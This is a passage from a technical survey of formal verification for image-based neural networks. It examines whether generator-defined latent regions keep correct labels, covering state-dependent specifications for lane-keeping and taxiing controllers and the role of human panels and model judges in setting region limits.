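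Yuan and colleagues then argue that the segment contains all the intended images and no others. They say it could miss an intended image only if two different latent vectors produced the same image, which the left-hand inequality rules out. They add that an unintended image could appear only where the content jumped, and the right-hand inequality rules out such jumps.

The argument about jumps doesn't work for class changes. A 3 becomes an 8 when the gaps on its left side close. The strokes can grow a little at a time, so no jump occurs and C can stay small. Independence doesn't help either, because closing the gaps may be the only thing that changes. Since labels are discrete, people will stop calling the digit a 3 at some point on any continuous path from a 3 to an 8.

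The argument about missing images assumes that every intended image is G(z) for some z. An open-looped 6 that the generator can't produce has no latent vector, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. Yuan and colleagues treat changes absent from the generator's training data as out of scope. They advise users to retrain the generator with examples of those changes, and in their experience a few dozen were enough.

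The training data restricts the region. In an experiment with drawings of rectangles, the generator reproduced only the kinds of change present in its training images, and none larger than those images showed. Yuan and colleagues infer that an eye will not turn into a nose, because no real face looks like that. This gives reason to expect few impossible images, but it does not prevent class changes, because a digit generator is trained on many 3s and many 8s.

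They measured correctness only for geometric changes, since the right result for a change of style or facial expression is hard to establish. They drew the smallest rectangle around the object and checked whether the rectangle's position, angle and size changed independently and gradually. Every check of gradual change passed. But a 3 and an 8 of the same height, width and slant can have the same rectangle, so the test could not have detected one turning into the other.

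In practice, researchers keep the correct label the same by choosing which changes to certify. For a network that steers a car, Yuan and colleagues used only rain and fog, leaving out changes to geometry and content because these alter the correct steering angle. With the heaviest of three fog settings, the verifier certified 61.7% of 500 images.

In other cases, it is less clear that the label should stay the same. One of their networks compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. As the nose in one photograph changed size, the network kept its answer on between 90.3% and 95.2% of the segment. At some point the change makes the face a different person's, but that point can't be identified from the latent direction. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues count a digit classifier as more robust the farther a digit can turn before the answer changes. Their best network kept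 its answer up to 90 degrees on average, enough to turn a 6 on its side.

### Dimensions trained on a known change

In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) assign meanings to latent directions during training, instead of finding directions afterwards and accepting whatever meaning they happen to have. They reserve some latent dimensions for particular changes and train them on images with a known amount of change. For a dimension that controls glasses, 0 would mean no glasses and 1 would mean glasses. They produced many of the images themselves by rendering 3D models from chosen angles or by warping traffic signs and blending them into street scenes.

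They also balanced the data so that every class had enough examples of the change. This supports the label because, when tilted signs are about as common in every class, knowing that a sign is tilted doesn't help identify it, so training a dimension to represent tilt should not make it represent the class as well. CelebA had no such balance for moustaches, which appear almost only on male faces.

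Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of specification:

- A segment joins the encodings of two images that differ in the intended way, such as two views of one chair.
- An axis varies one or more trained dimensions around an image's encoding, by up to ε in each direction.
- A region, in their narrower sense, varies every latent dimension by up to ε.

For a segment, the labels at both ends are known and the labels in between are assumed. For an axis, the assumption that the label stays the same depends on how the axis's dimensions were trained. For a region, it depends only on closeness to the original encoding. The verification results were also weakest for regions. The largest ε that could be verified was 0.01, and only for fewer than 10% of the cases tested.

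When they decoded samples along individual dimensions, the object's class stayed the same more consistently on trained dimensions than on untrained ones. Only some of the untrained dimensions changed the class. They observed this in sample images and didn't report a rate, but it fits their verification results. On many inputs, the network provably kept its answer over almost the whole range of a trained dimension, but over much smaller ranges of the untrained ones. Part of that difference may be correct behaviour, because a network should change its answer when a chair turns into a table.

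Hanspal and Lomuscio say that an encoding may be loose or incomplete. It is loose if a latent vector in the specified set corresponds to an unintended image, for which the label may be wrong. It is incomplete if an intended image has its encoding outside the set, which leaves real images uncovered. They don't claim to solve either problem, but they offer two measurements of how serious the problems are.

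To check a segment, they encode real intermediate views and measure how far the encodings lie from the segment, dividing by the square root of the number of latent dimensions. The distances were mostly small compared with those for an untrained latent space. A small distance is good evidence that the segment passes near the intended views, but it doesn't establish that every point on the segment decodes to one of them.

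The test for an axis is to encode an image with a known change, then divide the largest value on any dimension trained for a different change by the value on the dimension trained for this one. Conditional training brought this ratio well below 1, so the trained changes rarely showed up on each other's dimensions. But the object's class is not one of the trained changes, so a dimension could score well and still alter the class.

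Their design also means that a certificate covers internal features of f, the network under test, rather than images. The encoder sits on top of f's early layers, and its last stage is invertible. The verifier runs that stage backwards on a set of latent vectors to get a set of internal features, then passes those through the rest of f. It never produces an image, which makes the proofs much faster. Testing uses the decoder only to turn counterexamples into images. On CelebA segments, only 34% of the latent counterexamples also changed f's answer when decoded, although a short search nearby always found one that did.

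Hanspal and Lomuscio consider the objection that f helps to define its own test. They reply that f's early layers and the added stage together work like any other encoder, and that f is certainly stable between two images that share a latent vector. That is true, but stability is a fault when the images should get different labels. For example, if f's early layers can't distinguish a 3 from an 8, the two digits share a latent vector and get the same answer.

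### Giving the label to the generator

Another way to control the class is to make it an input. A class-conditional generator takes a class c along with z, and learns from labelled images to generate images of c. To build a region of hens, an engineer sets c to "hen" and varies z. The resulting images don't need to be labelled afterwards, provided that the generator has learned the class well. It will also have learned any mistakes in its training labels.

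*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* uses generators of this kind for everyday objects and chest X-rays. Its framework, AuditAI, consists of unit tests, each of which specifies a variation and a standard the model must meet under it. For example, a face classifier might have to keep 95% accuracy while the head is within a certain angle of the camera. A user can later encode a new image and check whether it falls within the verified range.

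For faces and photographs of towers, the AuditAI researchers used generators trained without class labels and found the latent codes for particular features. To test an eyeglasses detector, they varied pose and expression and held the eyeglasses code fixed. To test a detector of vegetation on towers, they varied clouds and brightness and held the vegetation code fixed. Clouds don't affect whether a real tower has vegetation on it, so it is reasonable to expect the label to stay the same. But the vegetation stays in the image only if the generator separates the two features well enough that changing the clouds doesn't remove it.

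To check whether the generated X-rays matched their intended labels, they produced 1,000 images at each of four radii and ran an existing pneumonia detector, trained on real patients, on them. Its accuracy fell from 85% at a radius of 0.5 to 84%, 81% and then 75% at a radius of 2.0. They concluded that the generated images were highly reliable.

The detector makes mistakes of its own, so 85% may be as well as it can do. The fall of 10 points needs another explanation. Suppose that every label was right at the smallest radius, and that the detector remains 85% accurate about whatever an X-ray really shows. If a share q of the images has the wrong label, the measured accuracy is

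0.85(1 − q) + 0.15q,

which equals 0.75 when q is 1/7. On these assumptions, about one X-ray in seven at the largest radius shows the wrong condition. But the images may instead have become harder to read, or less like the real X-rays that the detector learned from, in which case fewer labels are wrong.

A radiologist could tell these explanations apart, but the people in the AuditAI study were instead asked to pick out the generated X-ray from a pair. The researchers used the answers to decide which radii still gave realistic images. Realism doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since a realistic X-ray labeled "pneumonia" could show healthy lungs.

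### Captions, viewpoints and scene models

Newer methods support the label in other ways, and some hardly support it at all. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, need neither image pairs nor a generator. They certify vision-language models, which turn images and captions into vectors of length 1 in a shared space and classify an image by its closest caption. To make a dumpling more triangular, they take the vectors of two captions, one of which mentions the triangular shape, and find the plane that contains both. They split the image's vector into a part in that plane, of length r, and a perpendicular part z⊥, and turn only the part in the plane:

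γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane and φ controls how triangular the dumpling is. Because the classifier only compares distances to captions, a formula gives the exact values of φ at which its answer changes.

In their example, a photograph of gyoza (Japanese dumplings) keeps that label until φ reaches 0.77 of its range, after which the model labels it "samosa". This may not be an error, because samosas are triangular and the real photographs closest to the end of the range were labeled "samosa". The method holds z⊥ fixed to preserve everything unrelated to the two captions, but the caption "a photo of triangular gyoza" names the class, so the rotation can affect the class too. The result is best read as showing where the model's answer changes, without establishing whether it should change there.

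Keeping the label is better justified when only the viewpoint changes, because the object stays the same. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) applies this idea to radar images. A diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in steps, redraws the object from randomly chosen angles, and the method combines the classifier's outputs on these views into a consensus. The method requires the diffusion model to preserve the label but includes no proof that it does. The model has to infer the far side of an object from a picture of the near side, and it could draw a different object. The consensus also uses only a sample of views, whereas a certificate has to cover all of them.

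*Abstract Rendering* (2025) avoids guesswork by starting from a model of the whole scene, made of coloured 3D blobs called Gaussian splats (more than 750,000 in the largest tests). Given a range of camera positions and directions, the method computes rigorous bounds on every image the camera could take. The camera's pose serves as the latent vector. Moving the camera cannot turn a mug into a bowl, because the scene never changes. A fixed label is therefore strongly justified if the scene model is accurate and the mug stays in view. The guarantee is narrow, since it covers one scene and only the movement of the camera. The researchers leave changes to the scene for future work.

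Whether it is justified to assume that the label stays the same across a region depends on what the perception network has to report. If the camera moves, the label "mug" is still correct, but the distance to the mug changes. Akinwande and colleagues work on controllers that act on camera images, and they build their image model around latent variables with a physical meaning. Their model reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than adversarially trained generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. When a latent variable represents a physical quantity such as position, an engineer may be able to calculate how the correct output should change instead of assuming that it stays the same.

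## Letting the required answer change with pose and position

As a car drifts towards a lane marking, its distance from the marking changes, so a fixed distance can't be the correct answer throughout. If the generator takes this distance as an input, the correct answer for each image is the value of that input.

Some researchers therefore put this rule into the specification. Let s be the state of the scene, such as the car's position and angle, let λ(s) be the quantity that f should report, and let ε be the tolerance. The state-dependent specification is

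for all s in B, |f(G(s)) − λ(s)| ≤ ε.

Every image in the infinite family now has its own label.

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved a specification of this kind for a world simple enough to need no learned generator. Their world is a flat road with three painted lines, and an exact formula gives the brightness of every pixel for any camera position. A network estimates the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from the image. Their program, Tiler, cuts the possible states into small rectangles. Within a rectangle, the true offset lies between l and u, and a verifier shows that the network's answer lies between l′ and u′. The error is then at most

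max(u′ − l, u − l′).

For example, if the true offset is between 10.0 and 10.1 and the network's output is between 9.8 and 10.6, the error is at most 0.6. Tiler used 960,000 rectangles. The largest error bound was 12.66 on a scale of 80, but the bound was below 2.65 for 99% of the state space. Sampled images produced errors of up to 9.12, so the largest bound was at most 3.54 above the true maximum error.

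The labels in this proof are hard to dispute because the camera position determines the label and, through the formula, every pixel, but nobody has such a formula for a real road.

### Generate and Verify

In Generate and Verify, Serrano and colleagues replace the exact formula with a decoder trained to draw the scene from its state. The state consists of the car's distance d from a lane line, in metres, and its yaw angle θ, which is its heading relative to the line. Distances to the left of the line are negative.

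Serrano and colleagues collected 10,000 images from AirSim, a driving simulator, and recorded d and θ for each. They cropped every image to a square, converted it to black and white and shrank it to 16 by 16 pixels. They then trained the decoder to reproduce the small image from d and θ. They compared the reproductions with the originals using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that depends on local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. The SSIM was 0.823 on the images used to train the decoder.

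They trained the perception network separately, but on the same images, to estimate d. The requirement is

|f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25

for every d from −3 to −0.37 metres and every θ from −0.03 to 0.17 radians (about −2 to 10 degrees). With the same tolerance, one fixed answer could be right over at most half a metre of that 2.63-metre range.

A 20-by-20 grid divides the region into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by half a degree. The solver dReal searches each cell for a state where the estimate is off by 0.25 metres or more. It proved that 218 cells (55%) contain no such state, found a counterexample in 56 (14%) and reached no conclusion in the other 126 (32%).

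The whole grid took 208 hours. The counterexamples were concentrated close to the line at negative yaw angles and almost 3 metres from it at positive ones. An engineer can use that pattern, for instance by generating more training images for those positions.

Each counterexample also comes with its label, because it is a state. If the state is d = −2.9 and θ = 0.15, for example, the correct answer is −2.9. Serrano and colleagues count it as an advantage that a program can use these results without anyone inspecting the images. But without inspection, nobody will notice if the decoder has drawn the line in the wrong place.

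### Accurate enough to stay on the runway

The tolerance of 0.25 metres was a choice, and whether an error of that size matters depends on what the car does with the estimate. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) avoids choosing a tolerance by verifying the consequences of the estimate.

Katz and colleagues studied a system that steers an aircraft as it taxis. A camera on the right wing supplies an image, and a network uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A simple rule turns the estimates into a steering angle, −0.74p − 0.44θ. They trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The generator takes p, θ and two further latent variables and produces the image the camera would capture. They joined the generator to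 the perception network so the verifier could work with four numbers instead of 128 pixels.

The verifier divides the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, it finds the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause. It then uses the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter in the next time step. A cell fails if it lies off the runway or if the aircraft could move from it into a cell that fails. The verifier repeats this rule until no more cells fail, which guarantees that an aircraft starting in any remaining cell stays on the runway.

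The guarantee covered every starting position across the runway's width, provided the heading error was reasonably small. The cells without a guarantee were near the edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably had no time to turn. A second analysis showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees would be near the centreline within 16 seconds and stay there.

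This is still a state-dependent specification, but the permitted error now varies with the state. Near the left edge, an error that steers the aircraft right may do no harm, while an equally large error that steers it left could take it off the runway.

Later work has mostly improved the verification. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, analyse several time steps together, which stops small overestimates from accumulating. For the taxiing aircraft, this cut the final set of reachable cells from 661 to 240. They also checked an emergency braking system on a grid of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed, proving 2,669 cells safe, finding failures in 3,463 and leaving 3,868 undecided. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell for the same generator, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the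 other 3,464. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar generator and includes tests of physical lane following.

Standard tools have been slow to support such specifications. The 2026 verification contest reuses the taxiing network and requires its output to stay within a margin of a linear function of the state. Ladner and colleagues report that the older specification format could not relate outputs to inputs in this way, so the benchmark's designers added connections that copy the state into the network's output. A new version of the format supports linear constraints directly.

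### Correct modulo the decoder

Serrano and colleagues describe their property as correctness "modulo the learned decoder". In the proof, each image's label is the state the decoder received. In an example from Cai and colleagues, "a car 5 metres ahead" means any image that one particular generator produces when given the number 5.

Suppose that the decoder receives a distance of 1.0 metre but draws the line where a camera would see it from 1.3 metres. A network that reads the image correctly answers 1.3 and violates the specification, which requires an answer between 0.75 and 1.25. A certified network therefore misreads the image by between 5 and 55 centimetres. A class change causes the same problem for an invariance specification, except that here the fault varies in size and can be measured.

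The number that matters for real use follows from a short calculation. Let x be a real image taken in state s. Then

|f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ |f(x) − f(G(s))| + |f(G(s)) − λ(s)|.

The certificate limits the last term to 0.25 metres. The term before it is the mismatch, which is how much f's answer changes when the decoder's image replaces the real one. If the mismatch never exceeds 0.1 metres, f's error on real images never exceeds 0.35 metres.

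An SSIM of 0.823 doesn't reveal the mismatch, because SSIM compares pixels, not distances. Katz and colleagues use a more demanding pixel comparison. For each training image, they search for the closest image the generator can produce for the same state, and they plot how often the gap stays below a given size. But the size of the gap doesn't show what differs between the two images. In the worst case for their chosen generator, the runway's edge line lay at a slightly different angle, and that angle is part of what the network has to read.

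A more direct check is to run f on both images and compare its answers. Katz and colleagues did this on a sample and found similar noise in the estimates. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, measured the difference for a braking system whose command runs from 0 to 1. Replacing the real camera image with their model's image changed the command by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.123 for a generator of the older kind. These are averages over test images, while the inequality needs a limit that holds in every state.

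Geng and colleagues also train their generator to make this difference small. When they gave this goal a very large weight, the error in the images grew to between 2.8 and 10.8 times its original size, while the commands hardly changed. The generator had learned to trigger the right command without drawing the scene well, so they chose a small weight. A generator trained with a large weight may match f at every point someone has checked, but there is little reason to trust it between those points.

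A separate network could read the state from the generated image instead. In one benchmark from the 2026 contest, a generator receives a distance, a second network estimates the distance from the generated image, and the two numbers must nearly match. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a check on whether the image fits the distance, so the requirement is the same as in Generate and Verify, except that the second network is trusted and the generator is tested. The second network is the discriminator used to train the generator, so the two could easily share errors.

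For a scene as simple as a lane line, one could locate the line in the generated image and use the camera's geometry to calculate its distance, without a second network. Small images limit the precision of any such check. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) notes that more poses produce identical images at lower resolutions. When two distances produce the same 16-by-16 image, no network can output the correct distance for both, so part of the tolerance has to cover that ambiguity.

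Comparing f's answers on real and generated images requires real images with measured states. Simulators provide the state automatically, which is why the lane, taxiing and braking studies all used simulated frames. Even if f's answers on generated and simulated images matched perfectly, the difference between simulated and camera images would remain unmeasured. In some applications, measuring the state in real images may be impossible. According to *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026), reliable pose labels for spacecraft exist only for synthetic images, and error limits calculated from those images can fail on real ones with no visible sign.

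Verification can also be done without a generator. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) measures a perception network's errors on recorded runs, calculates a separate statistical limit on them for each part of the state space, and uses these limits to work out where the system could go. This method doesn't depend on a decoder being accurate, but the limits hold only with a certain probability and for conditions like those of the recorded runs.

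### Invariance returns through unnamed latent variables

Distance and angle never determine the whole image. Paint wears off, the sun moves, and other cars come and go. To cover such variation, researchers give the decoder extra latent variables z alongside the state, and the requirement becomes

for all s in B and all z in Z, |f(G(s, z)) − λ(s)| ≤ ε.

The required answer depends on the state s but not on z, so the specification is an invariance specification in z. Like any other invariance specification, it requires that the intended change not affect the answer and that the decoder make only that change.

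Serrano and colleagues had trouble meeting the second condition in another experiment. They erased part of the lane line in about half of the training images, leaving gaps whose varying widths they did not record. An encoder learned to summarise whatever distance and angle did not explain as a single number, z, which came to control the gap. A gap in the paint does not move the line, so the first condition holds. But they found that the view stayed fixed while z varied only if they limited the encoder's capacity, so they reduced it to hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons. A larger encoder can store part of the pose in z, and the decoder then moves the line when z changes. Sample images suggest that the smaller encoder solved the problem, but they did not measure any remaining movement of the line, which would make the label wrong by the same distance.

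Of the 242 cells in this experiment, the solver proved 89, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided. The tolerance was now 0.5, and the distances ran only from −1 to −0.75. If both are in metres, as in the first experiment, a network that always output −0.9 would satisfy the specification in every cell. The 89 proofs are therefore weak evidence that f can estimate distances. The 88 counterexamples are more informative, since f did worse on those images than a constant output would have. In the first experiment, a constant output could have passed in at most 60 of the 400 cells, so the 218 proofs there are much stronger evidence.

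The range of an unnamed variable is also hard to choose. Katz and colleagues meant their two latent variables to capture the aircraft's position along the runway, which affects how much of a centreline dash is visible. They first used a range of −1 to 1 for each variable, but cut it to ±0.8 because the generator often produced artefacts near the ends. Cai and colleagues used ±0.01 for the four latent variables in the braking system. Neither range can be converted into metres of runway or hours of daylight.

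Geng and colleagues respond by removing z. With the same verifier, a generator with latent variables gave bounds 1.9 to 69 times as wide as theirs. But their model draws exactly one image for each state. It needs no invariance assumption because it leaves out the variation the assumption was meant to address, so a certificate covers only one version of each scene.

Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation as a labelled variable. Their model for colour images of the braking scene has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which runs from 0 to 90 degrees and which the simulator recorded for every training frame. The model first generates the scene from the state alone. The altitude can then only rescale or shift whole channels of the image, which makes it difficult for a change in the light to move the obstacle. This design still assumes invariance, but the assumption is well supported,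 because the sun's height does not affect the distance to a parked car and the model keeps the two separate. The restriction probably also makes it difficult to move a shadow across the road, because each adjustment applies to a whole channel.

### Categories need boundaries

A formula can give the correct distance because the state contains it. The same is true of some categories. The answer to "Is the car within a metre of the line?" changes from no to yes at one metre by definition. Most categories that people use have no such formula. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the state can record exactly how much of the body is still in view, but no formula gives the point at which "pedestrian" stops being the right answer. Similarly, knowing the angle of a rotated 6 isn't enough to work out where people start to read it as a 9.

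Yang and Rinard extend Tiler to classification in an appendix. They label each rectangle of states with the set of classes that occur in it. Tiler guarantees the network's answer in a rectangle only if the set contains a single class and the lowest possible score for that class is above the highest possible score for every other class. A rectangle that contains two classes therefore gets no guarantee, however good the network is.

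Smaller rectangles reduce the loss. A boundary that runs from one side of a 20-by-20 grid to the other passes through at least 20 of the 400 cells, or 5%, unless it follows the edges of the cells. On a 200-by-200 grid, the minimum is 200 of 40,000, or 0.5%. A finer grid doesn't help find the boundary, though, because Tiler can't start without λ.

When the required answer is a category, a state-dependent specification is a set of invariance specifications, one for each piece of the region, possibly with gaps between pieces where no answer is required. A verifier can easily handle each piece, but if a boundary is misplaced, the correct class changes inside one of the pieces. The generator cannot supply the boundaries, so someone has to look at the images and decide where they go.

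## People as the source of labels and of the region's limits

A 6 rotated along a latent axis stops being a 6 at the point where people no longer read it as one. Some researchers conclude that human judgement must supply the labels in a latent region and decide how far the region may extend. An engineer who agrees would show people images along the axis and end the region before the point where their answers change.

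If a program could use some measure of distance between images to determine which ones share a label, it could draw the region without a panel of people, at far lower cost. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

### A distance that matches people's labels

They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle O if it always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. That is, for any image x with label y, and any x₁ and x₂ with O(x₁) = y and O(x₂) ≠ y,

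dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

The angle of rotation fails this condition even for a single turning digit. In the earlier example, people read a 6 up to 80 degrees and a 9 from 130. They therefore read the image at 70 degrees as a 6, although it is 70 degrees from the upright 6 and only 65 from the 9 at 135. Pixel distances fail too. Tramèr and colleagues change a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways that are equally large by a standard pixel measure. One change replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds noise too faint to see.

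Their Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier f with f(x) = O(x) for every image. Someone with an aligned distance for digits can classify a new image by measuring its distance to one labelled example of each digit and copying the label of the nearest. If the new image is a 6, alignment guarantees that the example 6 is nearer than the other nine, however odd the handwriting, so the label is correct. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 when two images get the same label and to 1 when they don't.

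Alignment is therefore a very strong condition. If the distance also had to rule out unreadable images, it would need an eleventh class for "no label", and a grey blot would have to be nearer to a photograph of a cat than to any digit.

An approximate distance might still be useful, but existing ones don't match human vision closely even on simpler questions. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several metrics with the point at which people start to notice a shift, a rotation or a change of colour. None of the metrics matched human results across the different changes.

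### What a certificate needs from people

The lemma is about a distance that works everywhere. A certificate needs only a region around one chosen image in which the label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor "no label" }.

Even under a badly aligned distance, no image in a ball of radius less than ε*(x) has a different label from x. The angle of rotation, for example, is misaligned, but turning an upright 6 by less than 130 degrees never gives it a different label, and after a turn of up to 80 degrees it is still a 6.

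Poor alignment does reduce what the region can cover. With a radius below ε*(x), the region leaves out images that have the right label but differ from x in some large, harmless way, and f may misclassify them. With a larger radius, the region contains a class change. Tramèr and colleagues show that no radius avoids both faults, and they doubt that limits of this kind can ever protect a network against arbitrary attacks. But a certificate can have a more modest aim, since what it proves about a region that is too small is still correct.

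"As hard as" also needs some care, because people already solve the classification task, though slowly. A mail sorter can't wait for a panel to read each envelope, but an engineer can wait a week for certification, which happens before the machine goes into use. If a panel replaces the perfect classifier in the second half of the proof, the result is an aligned distance that takes a few minutes per pair of images. No verifier could use it, but the verifier needs only the finished box, which people can help choose beforehand.

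Finding where the label changes along a single axis may take little work. If it changes only once between 0 and 180 degrees, the panel can locate the change to within a degree by halving the interval eight times. A region with 32 latent dimensions has no such shortcut, and the panel can look at only a small part of it.

The lemma gives good reason to believe that no simple formula will replace people across all images, but it doesn't show that people have to judge every region. Geometry can determine the answer when the camera moves around a fixed mug, or when a driver's distance from a lane line changes.

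### Limits drawn from human performance

Human performance can determine how far a region extends. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measures how much an image can change before people's performance suffers, and requires a network to cope with the same range. Wong and Kolter instead took their radius from the largest change in a set of image pairs, which has no direct connection to what people can recognise.

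They first need a scale for "how much". The settings of the software that alters the image won't do, because the same setting has different effects on different images: extra brightness helps in a dark photograph and hides the object in a bright one. They use a score called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives and equals 1 for a perfect copy. The visual change is

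Δᵥ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF otherwise.

About 2,000 people on a crowdsourcing site then saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each, followed by visual noise, and chose between "car" and "not car". The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. For each of eight changes, such as frost or blur, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of an original and an altered image. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers grouped the pairs by Δᵥ, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find the level at which people did significantly worse on the altered images than on the originals.

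This gives two limits for each change. People are as accurate as on the originals up to the first limit, and they give the same answers as before, right or wrong, up to the second. Each limit becomes a requirement on the network. For frost, its average accuracy must not fall while Δᵥ is at most 0.84, and its answers must stay as consistent while Δᵥ is at most 0.91. Checking the second requirement takes no labels. None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although on ImageNet photographs with frost none fell short in accuracy by more than about half a percentage point.

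A certificate can't use these limits unchanged, because they describe averages and an invariance specification covers every image. People's average accuracy can stay steady while some images become unreadable and others become easier. Something like this may have happened with contrast, where accuracy stayed steady up to a visual change of 0.77 but the consistency limit was only 0.28. The lower limit is safer for a certificate, though it is also an average.

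The statistical test also tends to enlarge the region. Suppose people are right on 98% of the originals. If they give 50 answers at some level of frost, a standard test at the 5% level detects a fall in accuracy only if they make at least 4 errors (8%). With 250 answers, 10 errors (4%) are enough. A small experiment therefore tends to produce a looser limit than a large one. A cautious engineer should instead extend the region only as far as the answers show that accuracy is still high.

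The limits also depend on the images. On CIFAR-10's small, blurry pictures, both limits for frost fell to 0.61. Generators used in verification often produce even smaller images, so they need their own experiments.

VIF suits noise, blur and changes of light, but not a turning head or a rotating digit. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the work to 14 image changes, 16 categories and 7,718 people, and they note the same restriction to pixel-level changes. Engineers can most easily defend a fixed label for those changes. For pose or shape, one could plot people's accuracy directly against the latent variable. But latent distance has the same problem as raw software settings, since a step of the same length may barely alter one face and hide half of another. The experiment would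 have to measure the limit separately for each starting image, or leave a wide margin. Shen and colleagues also found that different kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, so one experiment might cover several kinds and save money.

### Time, instructions and agreement

Hu and colleagues showed each image for only 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with a machine fair. People who look longer can give different labels. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues asked 24 people to choose between two names for an object shown either upright or at an unusual angle.

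| Viewing time | Correct when upright | Correct in an unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Unlimited (about 2 seconds on average) | 98.0% | 98.9% |

A viewer who guesses will be right half the time. If everyone who failed to recognise a rotated object guessed, about 40% of viewers recognised it after 40 milliseconds, 77% after 150 milliseconds and 98% with unlimited time. A region limited to images that people recognise quickly would leave out many that the same people can recognise two seconds later.

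People's unhurried answers are better for deciding which label is correct. Limiting the region to images that people recognise at a glance is cautious, because such images will seldom puzzle them when they look longer. But the requirement on f then leaves out the harder images. Brief viewing makes more sense when the requirement is about speed, such as what a driver would notice in time to brake.

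Whether an image counts as valid also depends partly on how the experimenter words the question. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a viewer who failed to recognise a stretcher may work it out on seeing the options "stretcher" and "matchstick". The same viewer might give no label if asked only what the picture shows.

Labelling instructions for ImageNet proved hard to write. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images with a trained team. They first asked for every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. They then asked only for objects that stand out at first sight. The team also had to settle questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face, and it revised its definitions repeatedly. Under the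 final rules, about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 3.8% of the images showed nothing from the 1,000 classes, and 33.3% had more than one correct label. Earlier relabelling projects had put that last share between 11.0% and 21.6%.

If an image can have several correct labels, the oracle should return a set L(x) instead of a single label. A fixed answer y is then correct throughout a region if

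y is in L(G(z)) for all z in B.

This condition is easier to meet than the original one. Suppose a generator gradually adds a keyboard to a picture of a computer mouse. "Keyboard" becomes a correct answer, but "mouse" is still correct, so there is no class change. If f switches to "keyboard", the verifier returns a counterexample even though f has made no error.

People also disagree, and the experimenter has to choose how much agreement to require. Suppose everyone reads the rotated 6 as a 6 up to 60 degrees, and the share of people who do so then falls by 1.5 percentage points per degree. The region for "6" ends at 93 degrees if a bare majority is enough, at 80 if 70% must agree, and at 67 if 90% must agree.

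Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that labels had changed, so they applied their 70% agreement threshold to the new label. Under that rule, an altered 6 that 60% of people call a 9 doesn't count as a class change, but it doesn't belong in a region labelled "6". To be cautious, an engineer setting a region's limits should therefore require high agreement on the original label.

Some studies drop the images that people disagree about. *DILLEMA* (2025), for instance, discarded questions on which fewer than four of five people agreed. This is reasonable when calculating an error rate on a test set, but discarding an image from the survey does not remove it from the latent region, so the certificate still covers it.

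People may not agree on whether an image has a label. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked people whether generated test cases, each with an image and a written prompt, were interpretable. Agreement was 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the choice was yes or no, two people gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

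### Multimodal models as judges

Panels are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, to judge images instead. Such a model could label thousands of images from a latent region overnight. Whether its labels can replace people's depends heavily on the task.

The highest agreement comes from narrow questions. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses models to answer pass-or-fail questions about generated pictures. Its judging procedure matched the majority of three people on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3%. But on 117 questions that depended on finding specific evidence in the picture, a model that answered directly matched people only 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model had to ground its answer in the evidence first.

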